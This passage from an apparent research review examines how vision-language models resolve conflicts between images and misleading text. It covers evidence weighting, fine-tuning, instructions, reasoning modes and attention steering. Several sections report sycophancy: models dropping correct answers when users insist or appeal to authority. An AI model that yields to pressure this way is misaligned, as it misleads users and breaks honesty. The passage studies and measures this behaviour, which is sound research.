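| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 2.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.44 | 2.03 | 2.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 2.01 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.29 | 1.85 | 3.03 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1.86 | 2.83 | 3.07 |

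The text provided stronger evidence than the image for every model on every dataset. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text clearly more weight on two of the three datasets, and measurement noise may explain part of that difference. When Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to averages instead of individual questions, the model's ratio of text weight to image weight on RealworldQA fell from 1.44 to 1.09.

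Qwen3.5-4B has almost the same weight ratio on DocVQA and RealworldQA, but with undamaged inputs it favours the image on DocVQA and the text on RealworldQA. The difference comes from the evidence ratio, which doubles from 1.44 on DocVQA to 2.88 on RealworldQA.

"Stronger evidence" here means stronger for the model being tested. The passages state their answers, while a model may misread the image. The four main models preferred the image's answer in 69% to 91% of cases when given only the image, and the text's answer in 92% to 96% when given only the text. Image evidence can be weak because the model misperceives the picture, the picture is ambiguous, or the dataset label is wrong.

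The formula also doesn't determine which answer is right. If a user asks what colour the carrot in the photograph is, the answer should come from the photograph, however plainly a caption contradicts it. A model that combines the two as independent evidence is consistent, but it can still give the wrong answer.

### How uncertain the model is about each source

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built ConText-VQA, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *When Modalities Conflict*. They drew coloured shapes and made the pictures harder by shrinking the target, partly hiding it or adding other shapes. They made the text harder by replacing a direct statement, such as "The square is blue", with one that required reasoning, such as that the square is the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings.

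They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads it over several. If $H_t$ is the entropy with the text alone and $H_v$ the entropy with the image alone, the relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

If $H_t = 0.5$ and $H_v = 1.5$, for example, $\Delta H$ is −1, so the model is more certain about the text. All six models tested, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, became steadily less likely to follow the text as $\Delta H$ rose. The analysis covered only cases in which the model answered correctly from the text alone and from the image alone.

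The models differed in their "balance point", the value of $\Delta H$ at which they followed each source half the time. It was negative for the Qwen models, so the text had to be easier than the image to be followed half the time. For the LLaVA models it was near or above zero, which means no clear preference or a lean towards text. The text was easier for most models overall, but the Qwen models' preference for images offset this, while the LLaVA models had no such preference.

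Comparing models by their balance points can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing how often they follow each source. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, apparently because it found more of these images easier than the text. But Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point, and so the stronger preference for images. A text preference ratio combines a model's preference with how easy it finds each source.

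Zhang and colleagues also tracked which answer each model favoured at each layer. Near its balance point, LLaVA-1.6-7B switched between the two answers an average of 1.43 times, compared with 0.71 times when one source was clearly easier.

### When the text is only an expectation

Images compete with learned expectations in much the same way. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures that defy common sense, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. The prompts contained no false description. For each of eleven open-weight models, they kept about 400 pictures for which the model preferred the expected answer when it had no image. They then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted

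$$\log\frac{P(\text{image wins})}{1 - P(\text{image wins})} = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

where $\tau$ is the clarity of the image, $\pi$ is the strength of the expectation, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted for each model.

Clearer images and weaker expectations both made models more likely to give the image's answer. Both effects were distinguishable from zero in ten of the eleven models, but the effect of the expectation was uncertain in Gemma 3 12B. Image clarity also mattered for three proprietary models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon).

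The effects of image clarity and expectation strength added up, with little sign that one changed the other. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred images at a fixed input size for seven models, and the strongest blur made the models' answers follow the image 20 to 48 percentage points less often, whether the expectation was weak, medium or strong. The size matters because many models shrink an image before processing it, which removes much of the blur. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the estimated effect of clarity was near zero when they blurred the full-size image and 0.31 when they blurred it after shrinking.

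Together, clarity and expectation explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between items. This is compatible with the much better fit of the Bayesian formula, because the two studies differed in what they measured and predicted. Barua and colleagues measured how strongly each particular image and passage moved the model, while Vankadaru and DuTell used the level of blur or noise, which can be the same for an obvious eagle and a barely recognisable one. Vankadaru and DuTell also predicted which answer the model would choose, which is harder than predicting the degree of preference. Their result shows that both factors matter, but most of what decides an individual case remains unexplained.

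A clearer image also helps only up to a point. On heavily blurred pictures, restoring just the unexpected object raised the image's success rate by 10 to 35 points in all nine models tested. Sharpening that object in an already clear picture helped none of them, so a better picture is unlikely to correct a model that calls a clearly visible eagle a parrot.

### The same words as text and as an image

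A sentence can state an answer more directly than a photograph can. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed that difference by giving models a passage either as ordinary text or as an image of the same words. Each passage contradicted an answer that the model had consistently given from memory to a factual question.

They tested 13 models and scored each with a gap from −100 to 100. If $F_I$ is how often the model adopted the passage's answer from the image and $F_T$ how often it did so from the text, the gap is

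$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T}$$

A positive gap means that the model followed the passage more often when it was shown as an image than as text. In a second test, the model received a text and an image that supported different answers, both contrary to its memory, and the gap compares how often it chose each one. The table shows nine of the models. The conflicting passages in ConflictQA were written by language models. NQ-SWAP uses real passages in which the name that answers the question has been replaced.

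| Model | One passage, ConflictQA | One passage, NQ-SWAP | Image then text, ConflictQA | Text then image, ConflictQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +42.9 | +22.6 | +79.4 | +84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.3 | +3.8 | +1.8 | +63.4 |
| GPT-4o | +9.8 | −14.7 | +4.4 | −19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +4.1 | +3.8 | −69.0 | +73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +2.3 | +5.5 | −19.4 | +65.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.3 | +3.4 | −93.0 | +58.8 |
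| InternVL3-38B | +0.5 | +8.5 | −21.3 | +84.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −9.2 | −34.2 | −95.5 | −94.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −5.3 | −9.8 | −81.6 | −85.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the ConflictQA passages 2.5 times as often when they came as images rather than text. GPT-5.4 also favoured images on both datasets, but GPT-4o did so on only one. For most open-weight models, it made little difference whether a single passage came as text or as an image. The LLaVA models favoured text throughout. LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, the family with some of the strongest text bias in Deng and colleagues' results. The phrase "blind faith in text" therefore fits LLaVA-NeXT better than it fits the newer models.

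When given two conflicting passages on ConflictQA, the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 models mostly followed whichever came last. Because their choice reverses with the order of the inputs, it is hard to explain as a preference for either format. Phi-3.5 instead favoured text that came first.

Even LLaVA's preference for text may partly reflect poor legibility. Lee and colleagues prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, by splitting them into views of 336 by 336 pixels. With no change to the model's parameters, Qwen's gap on NQ-SWAP went from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. Small print is probably harder to read in this format, which would weaken the image's evidence, although Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation. Preparing LLaVA's images Qwen's way raised LLaVA's gap by only 4 points, so image preparation doesn't fully explain the difference between the models.

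These results apply to pictures of text. A model that readily believes a scanned page may still doubt what it sees in a photograph.

### When the picture is the easier source

An image can be clearer evidence than text. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) gave five models problems in two forms, such as a polynomial's formula and its graph, with the text altered to contradict the image. In the polynomial example, the models had to find the roots, the points where the graph crosses zero. Finding them from the formula takes algebra, but the graph marks them in red.

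For polynomials of degree 1, where the algebra is trivial, models strongly favoured the formula. From degree 2 upwards, they relied increasingly on the graph. They shifted similarly when using a text table of links and a drawing to tell whether two points in a network were connected. Most models relied entirely on the drawing once a network had 32 or more links.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also measured accuracy from each source alone, so we can check whether models favour the source they answer more accurately from. The four models with complete results did so in 15 of 20 model-task pairs, across five tasks. GPT-4o accounts for three of the five exceptions. The table shows its results, and the last column is the percentage of answers that followed the image minus the percentage that followed the text.

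| Task for GPT-4o | Accuracy, altered text alone | Accuracy, image alone | Preference for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected points in a network | 84.3% | 96.0% | +52.3 |
| Convex or concave function | 90.2% | 92.5% | −65.2 |
| Roots of a polynomial | 34.3% | 98.8% | +42.3 |
| Science questions | 89.8% | 84.8% | +19.1 |
| Positions of objects in photographs | 95.9% | 67.7% | +6.9 |

On convexity, GPT-4o was about equally accurate with either source but favoured the text by 65 points. On object positions, it was 28 points more accurate with the text yet slightly favoured the image. Relative accuracy is therefore a useful guide to which source the model favours, but it leaves some strong preferences unexplained. Confidence might explain them, since a model can be much surer of one source even when it is equally accurate with both, but the study did not measure confidence.

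### Two ways for a larger model to resist

A larger model can resist false text because it gets stronger evidence from the image or because it gives text less weight. The carrot example shows why accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations. The table uses invented numbers, with a prior of 0 throughout.

| Model | Text: weight × evidence | Image: weight × evidence | Total | Probability of "orange" |
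|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.6 × 4 | 1.0 × (−2) | +0.4 | 60% |
| Larger model that reads images better | 0.6 × 4 | 1.0 × (−3) | −0.6 | 35% |
| Larger model that gives text less weight | 0.35 × 4 | 1.0 × (−2) | −0.6 | 35% |

Both larger models now answer "purple" and would get the same score on this question. If the photograph were too blurry to provide any evidence, the model that reads images better would answer "orange" with a probability of 92%, and the one that gives text less weight would do so with a probability of 80%. The second model would also benefit less from an accurate caption.

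Measuring accuracy on the image alone doesn't separate the weight a model gives text from the strength of its image evidence. In the LLaVA-NeXT results on VQAv2, accuracy rose far more with size when the prompt contained a false description than when it did not. The 34B model may have given text less weight than the 7B model, or it may have been more confident in answers that both got right, which would strengthen its image evidence without raising its accuracy on the image alone.

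Barua and colleagues' results for larger models are a more direct test, and they suggest that the weights change with size in two of three families. The ratio of text weight to image weight fell on all three datasets from Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 7B and from Gemma 3 4B to 12B. The image weight rose in all six comparisons, and the text weight fell in five. The evidence ratio fell slightly on every dataset for Qwen2.5-VL but had no consistent direction for Gemma 3. At least in these two families, better reading of images is not the only reason a larger model might resist textual bias.

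Qwen3.5's weight ratio, by contrast, hardly changed between 4B and 9B, and its evidence ratio moved slightly towards text on RealworldQA. Yet the 9B model resisted false descriptions much better than the 4B model on Li and colleagues' benchmark. That benchmark uses different tasks and instructions, which may change how much weight a model gives to text.

Other size comparisons are less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-13B was generally less uncertain about images than the 7B version, as expected if larger models read images better. When Lee and colleagues tested models with two conflicting passages, the larger model favoured the image more in nine of twelve comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved Qwen2.5-VL. This could be because larger models give images more weight or because they read small print better.

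A larger model may also extract more information from the text. In tests by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B slightly favoured the image on science questions, by 6 points, while the 72B version favoured the text by 44. The 7B model could not solve the tasks without an image. The 72B model answered 87% of the science questions from the altered text alone and 55% from the image alone, so the text was much clearer evidence for that model.

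## Can training or instructions make a model of a given size more robust?

Training can make a model much more robust. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a 7B model answered 71% of questions correctly despite false descriptions, compared with 43% for an untuned 34B model from the same family. Instructions and step-by-step reasoning have smaller or less predictable effects. Training that makes a model resist false text also tends to reduce how much it benefits from accurate text.

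### Fine-tuning on true and false descriptions

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples chosen for a purpose. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 examples, split evenly among five kinds: text with no image, image questions with no added text, and image questions with accurate, false or irrelevant text. The image questions came from VQAv2 but were not among the test questions. The table shows percentage accuracy on VQAv2, with the untuned 34B model for comparison.

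| Model | No added text | Accurate text | Irrelevant text | False text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 92.3 | 79.4 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, fine-tuned | 77.5 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 71.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 93.1 | 79.6 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 92.8 | 83.7 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 84.2 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 82.7 |

Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's normalized accuracy with false text from 36% to 92%, while the untuned 34B model reached only 52%. The 7B model's size therefore doesn't explain why it was so easy to mislead. Deng and colleagues did not fine-tune the 34B model, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would gain as much.

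Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the text was accurate, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the text is wrong. If every prompt came with either an accurate or a false description, fine-tuning would raise LLaVA-NeXT-7B's overall accuracy when more than about 10% of the descriptions were false, and Qwen2-VL-7B's when more than about 15% were.

The examples without images helped keep the model from rejecting all text. With a suitable mixture, the model followed accurate descriptions up to 40 percentage points more often than false ones, compared with 12 points for the untuned 34B model. More training data lowered the text preference ratio for false descriptions from 58% to 25%, while the ratio for accurate ones stayed fairly steady.

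Fine-tuning on everyday photographs also helped with other material, though unevenly. The next table shows percentage accuracy averaged over accurate, false and irrelevant text.

| Dataset | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Fine-tuned | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (DocVQA) | 51.1 | 56.2 | 55.2 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 41.0 | 41.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 57.2 |
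| Brand names | 46.4 | 72.3 | 58.2 | 81.9 | 88.8 |

Accuracy improved least in mathematics, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the subject's distance from the training questions. Even Qwen2-VL-7B's 3-point gain in mathematics may have little to do with resisting text, because its accuracy with no added text rose by the same amount. The large gain on brand names is more convincing, although a separate table lists LLaVA-NeXT-7B's starting average as 52.1% instead of 46.4%. None of these tests includes a user who argues or insists, so it is unclear whether the training would help against persuasion.

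### Training a model to choose from a fixed list

The decision models in MM-SystemOneBias provide a second comparison at fixed size. Developers built seven of them from general-purpose VLMs, and Li and colleagues tested both versions. The table shows the error introduction rate (EIR) under false text and the error correction rate (ECR) under correct conclusions, both in per cent. Each cell gives the general-purpose model's result before the arrow and the decision model's after it. The ECR figures are averages over the four sources, including a previous system and a software tool.

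| General-purpose model | Decision model | EIR, false conclusion | EIR, false description | ECR, correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | d1-3B | 25.0 → 9.6 | 31.0 → 12.5 | 52.8 → 28.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | d3-mini | 61.3 → 10.0 | 51.6 → 23.7 | 78.8 → 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Clef-Flash | 47.6 → 17.0 | 32.7 → 10.8 | 69.4 → 37.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | d3 | 47.1 → 15.2 | 29.3 → 17.7 | 71.6 → 44.9 |
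| Qwen3.8-27B | Clef | 47.1 → 19.3 | 29.3 → 12.1 | 71.6 → 44.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | JEV-27B-VL | 47.1 → 33.4 | 29.3 → 25.2 | 71.6 → 59.6 |

The table omits Jev-Omni, which accepts only one image at a time and so covers fewer tasks. It too lost less accuracy to false conclusions than Gemma 4 12B did on the tasks both models cover.

The largest change is in d3-mini, whose EIR from false conclusions was 51 points lower than that of its base model, Qwen3.5-4B. It was also far lower than that of the untuned Qwen3.8-27B, which has nearly seven times as many parameters. Weaker visual perception can't have been the main reason that Qwen3.5-4B followed false conclusions so often, since a model of the same size can resist most of them.

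In exchange, the decision models gained less from correct text. When the added conclusion was right, d3-mini fixed only 27% of its errors, about a third of Qwen3.5-4B's rate. Accurate descriptions raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 13 points but lowered d3-mini's by 3. Without added conclusions, d3-mini is more accurate than Qwen3.5-4B (79.4% against 72.7%), but by the earlier formula for their effect, Qwen3.5-4B would be more accurate if the conclusions were right more than about 82% of the time.

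False text affected the decision models even when it did not change their answers. In those cases, a false conclusion raised the probability of the answer it named by 7.5 points on average, compared with 14.3 points in the general-purpose models.

The developers used different data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training made the difference. Decision models can't hold a conversation, and the same training might not suit a chatbot. Later training also doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues found that successive training stages made InternVL3.5 more sycophantic.

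### Instructions and the order of the prompt

Telling a model to rely on the image takes much less compute than training it. Deng and colleagues added the sentence "Please focus on the image to answer the question" and compared it with a version that replaced "image" with "text". Averaged over the kinds of text, Qwen2-VL-7B's text preference ratio was 14.2% with the first sentence and 16.8% with the second.

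With false descriptions on VQAv2, the image instruction raised accuracy by 6 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 4 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, compared with 43 and 32 points from fine-tuning. On documents, the instruction lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average accuracy by 2 points. The prompts already included a warning that the text might contain errors, which may have limited the effect of a further instruction. Li and colleagues' image-first instruction cut the general-purpose models' error rate by 8 points.

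In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found larger effects on a benchmark where images and text conflict. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of four open-weight models gave the answer supported by the image.

| Model | Image alone | With conflicting text | Told to follow the image | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.4 | 32.7 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
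| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.4 | 47.3 | 61.1 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.8 | 33.5 | 38.8 | 33.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.5 | 30.1 | 41.9 | 37.4 |

The instruction raised every model's accuracy by 5 to 16 points, but each model remained at least 24 points below its accuracy with the image alone. The models could usually read the image, but directly asking them to use it did not make them do so reliably.

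Changing the order of the prompt is equally easy. Phi-3.5 favoured the text more strongly when it came first, whether the text was accurate, false or irrelevant. Deng and colleagues suggest that the language model inside the VLM had learned to favour certain positions. They tested order only in this model, and the best order may differ in others, since Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 mostly favoured the later of two conflicting passages.

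### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons at length before answering could use the extra steps to check the text against the image, or to justify what the text says. In V-FAT, Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B with and without its thinking mode. Thinking lowered average accuracy from 77.2% to 74.7% on multiple-choice questions and from 60.2% to 57.3% on open-ended ones. The average visual robustness score fell from 0.75 to 0.72.

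Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify the bias from misleading instructions. The results by level don't fit that explanation well. The largest drop, 4.3 points, came on multiple-choice questions at level 1, where the prompt contains nothing false. At level 3, where a false premise reinforces the model's expectation, multiple-choice accuracy rose slightly. If each accuracy covers 302 items, as seems likely from the arithmetic, the largest drop is 13 questions and could be due to chance.

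Thinking can also lower accuracy when there is no misleading text. Wu and Latecki (2026) found in *Describe, Don't Decide* that, on questions comparing two things in a photograph, Qwen3.5-9B scored 3.1 points lower in thinking mode than when it answered directly. Lai and Huang found a much larger gap between the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-235B, but the Thinking version was already 20 points less accurate before they added any text.

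Asking a model to reason step by step can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the model. In the table above, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 17 points and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's by 6. On another benchmark that Pan and colleagues used, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 7% to 79% and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B from 93% to 38%.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) examined how models reason when a user insists on a wrong answer. They gave five models questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure. The user's message took one of five forms, including a flat assertion, an appeal to authority and an appeal to what other people think. When this message came with the question, the models adopted the wrong answer in 17% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 60% (Mistral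 Small 4) of cases.

When pressure from the user made a model's final answer wrong, its reasoning was usually wrong too. To test whether the faulty reasoning caused the wrong answer, Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had switched to a wrong answer under all five forms of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, kept the user's message in the prompt, and asked for only the final answer. Across the three models where this was possible, the replacement restored 79.2% of the correct answers on mathematical figures but only 31.4% on pathology images.

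The mathematics result is good evidence that the reasoning influences the answer, although the model may just be copying a conclusion from the restored reasoning. The pathology questions have yes-or-no answers, so some of the original correct answers were probably guesses. A user could easily change a guessed answer, which may be why pathology had both the most sycophancy and the poorest recovery.

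Longer reasoning did not consistently increase or reduce sycophancy. Islam and colleagues found that reasoning doesn't prevent sycophancy, but they did not run the same models without reasoning, so they can't tell whether reasoning increases it.

They also tested whether a model holds its position better if it has already answered. The user objected only after the model had replied, and the model's correct reasoning stayed in the conversation. This was not a reliable defence, because Grok 4.2's rate of adopting the wrong answer fell from 37% to 11%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40% to 51%.

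### Describing first, then deciding without the image

Wu and Latecki separated looking from answering more strictly. Their questions ask, for example, whether two objects differ in colour. In one case, InternVL3-8B described a frisbee as white and a dress as red when asked about each separately, yet answered that their colours did not differ. Across eight models with 7B to 9B parameters, the models' own descriptions implied the right answer to 66.3% of the colour and material questions they had got wrong.

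The method asks the model to describe each object in a separate call, without showing it the original question. A fixed rule then compares the two descriptions, or the model compares them without the image. If a description is missing, the method keeps the model's direct answer. Average accuracy on 957 questions rose from 72.4% to 83.2%, slightly above the 82.8% that Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored by answering directly.

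That comparison makes size look more important than it was. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 82.2% with direct answers, less than a point below the 32B model from the same family. With the method, the 7B model reached 84.5%. It gained less than the other models because it replied "cannot tell" for 46% of the objects. With descriptions from InternVL2.5-8B, it reached 89.0%. Wu and Latecki report that a 12B and a 14B model also gained, but they did not apply the method to the 32B model.

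Accuracy improved most when the final step left out the image. When a model wrote its descriptions and answered in the same reply, average accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. When Wu and Latecki put the descriptions into a new prompt with the image, seven of the models gained 6.8 points on the colour and material questions, compared with 15.0 points without the image. With the image present, the models followed their descriptions 92% of the time when the descriptions agreed with their direct answers and 79% of the time when the two disagreed.

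The descriptions also had to cover what the question asked about. A general caption, used without the image, lowered accuracy by 3 points in the three models tested, because it mentioned both objects in at most half of the cases.

These questions contained no misleading text. The errors came from each model's own tendency to answer "same" or "different", so the gains can't be carried over to false captions. Lai and Huang tested a similar separation with false text, and it raised GPT-5.1's accuracy but lowered that of Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct. Keeping the text away from the description seems to help most when a model is otherwise easily misled. It may lower accuracy when the model is not, because the final step lacks whatever the description left out.

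### Steering attention towards one source

Pan and colleagues changed how a model processes the prompt, without retraining it. They looked for attention heads that influence whether the model follows the image or the text. For each conflict, let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the image's answer minus that of the text's answer. They ran the model on the image alone, on the text alone and on both. In the combined run, they then replaced one head's output with its output from the image-only run and measured how much $\Delta$ rose ($C_V$). They did the same with its output from the text-only run and measured how much $\Delta$ fell ($C_T$). The head's score is the average over examples of

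$$\min\big(\max(C_V, 0),\ \max(C_T, 0)\big)$$

A head scores highly only if it can push the answer in both directions. Ten examples were enough to choose 30 heads from more than 1,000.

To steer a model, the method adds $\alpha c$ to these heads' attention scores for the trusted source and subtracts the same amount for the other source. Here $c$ is the head's score relative to the highest-scoring head, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because attention weights depend exponentially on attention scores, this multiplies the ratio of the trusted source's weight to the other source's weight by $e^{2\alpha c}$. The main tests use $\alpha = 30$, which raises the ratio about 400-fold even for a head with $c = 0.1$, so the chosen heads give the other source almost no weight.

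On the benchmark in the table above, steering towards the image raised accuracy to 79.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 61.0% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 59.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 51.7% for InternVL3-8B. These accuracies are 10 to 22 points higher than when the models were instructed to follow the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, steering 30 random heads had almost no effect, while steering every head gave 77.1%. Steering a few carefully chosen heads is therefore enough, but it is only 2.4 points more accurate than steering them all.

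Steering still requires someone to decide which source to trust. If the answer is always the image, deleting the text works better, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored 85.4% with the image alone. Steering is more useful when the text is usually accurate. Pan and colleagues also tested a version that compares the model's predictions from each source and steers strongly only when they disagree. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this version kept most of the benefit of accurate text and still resisted conflicting text.

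The method needs access to a model's internal calculations, so users of proprietary models can't apply it. All four models in the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether larger models have similar heads and would gain as much.
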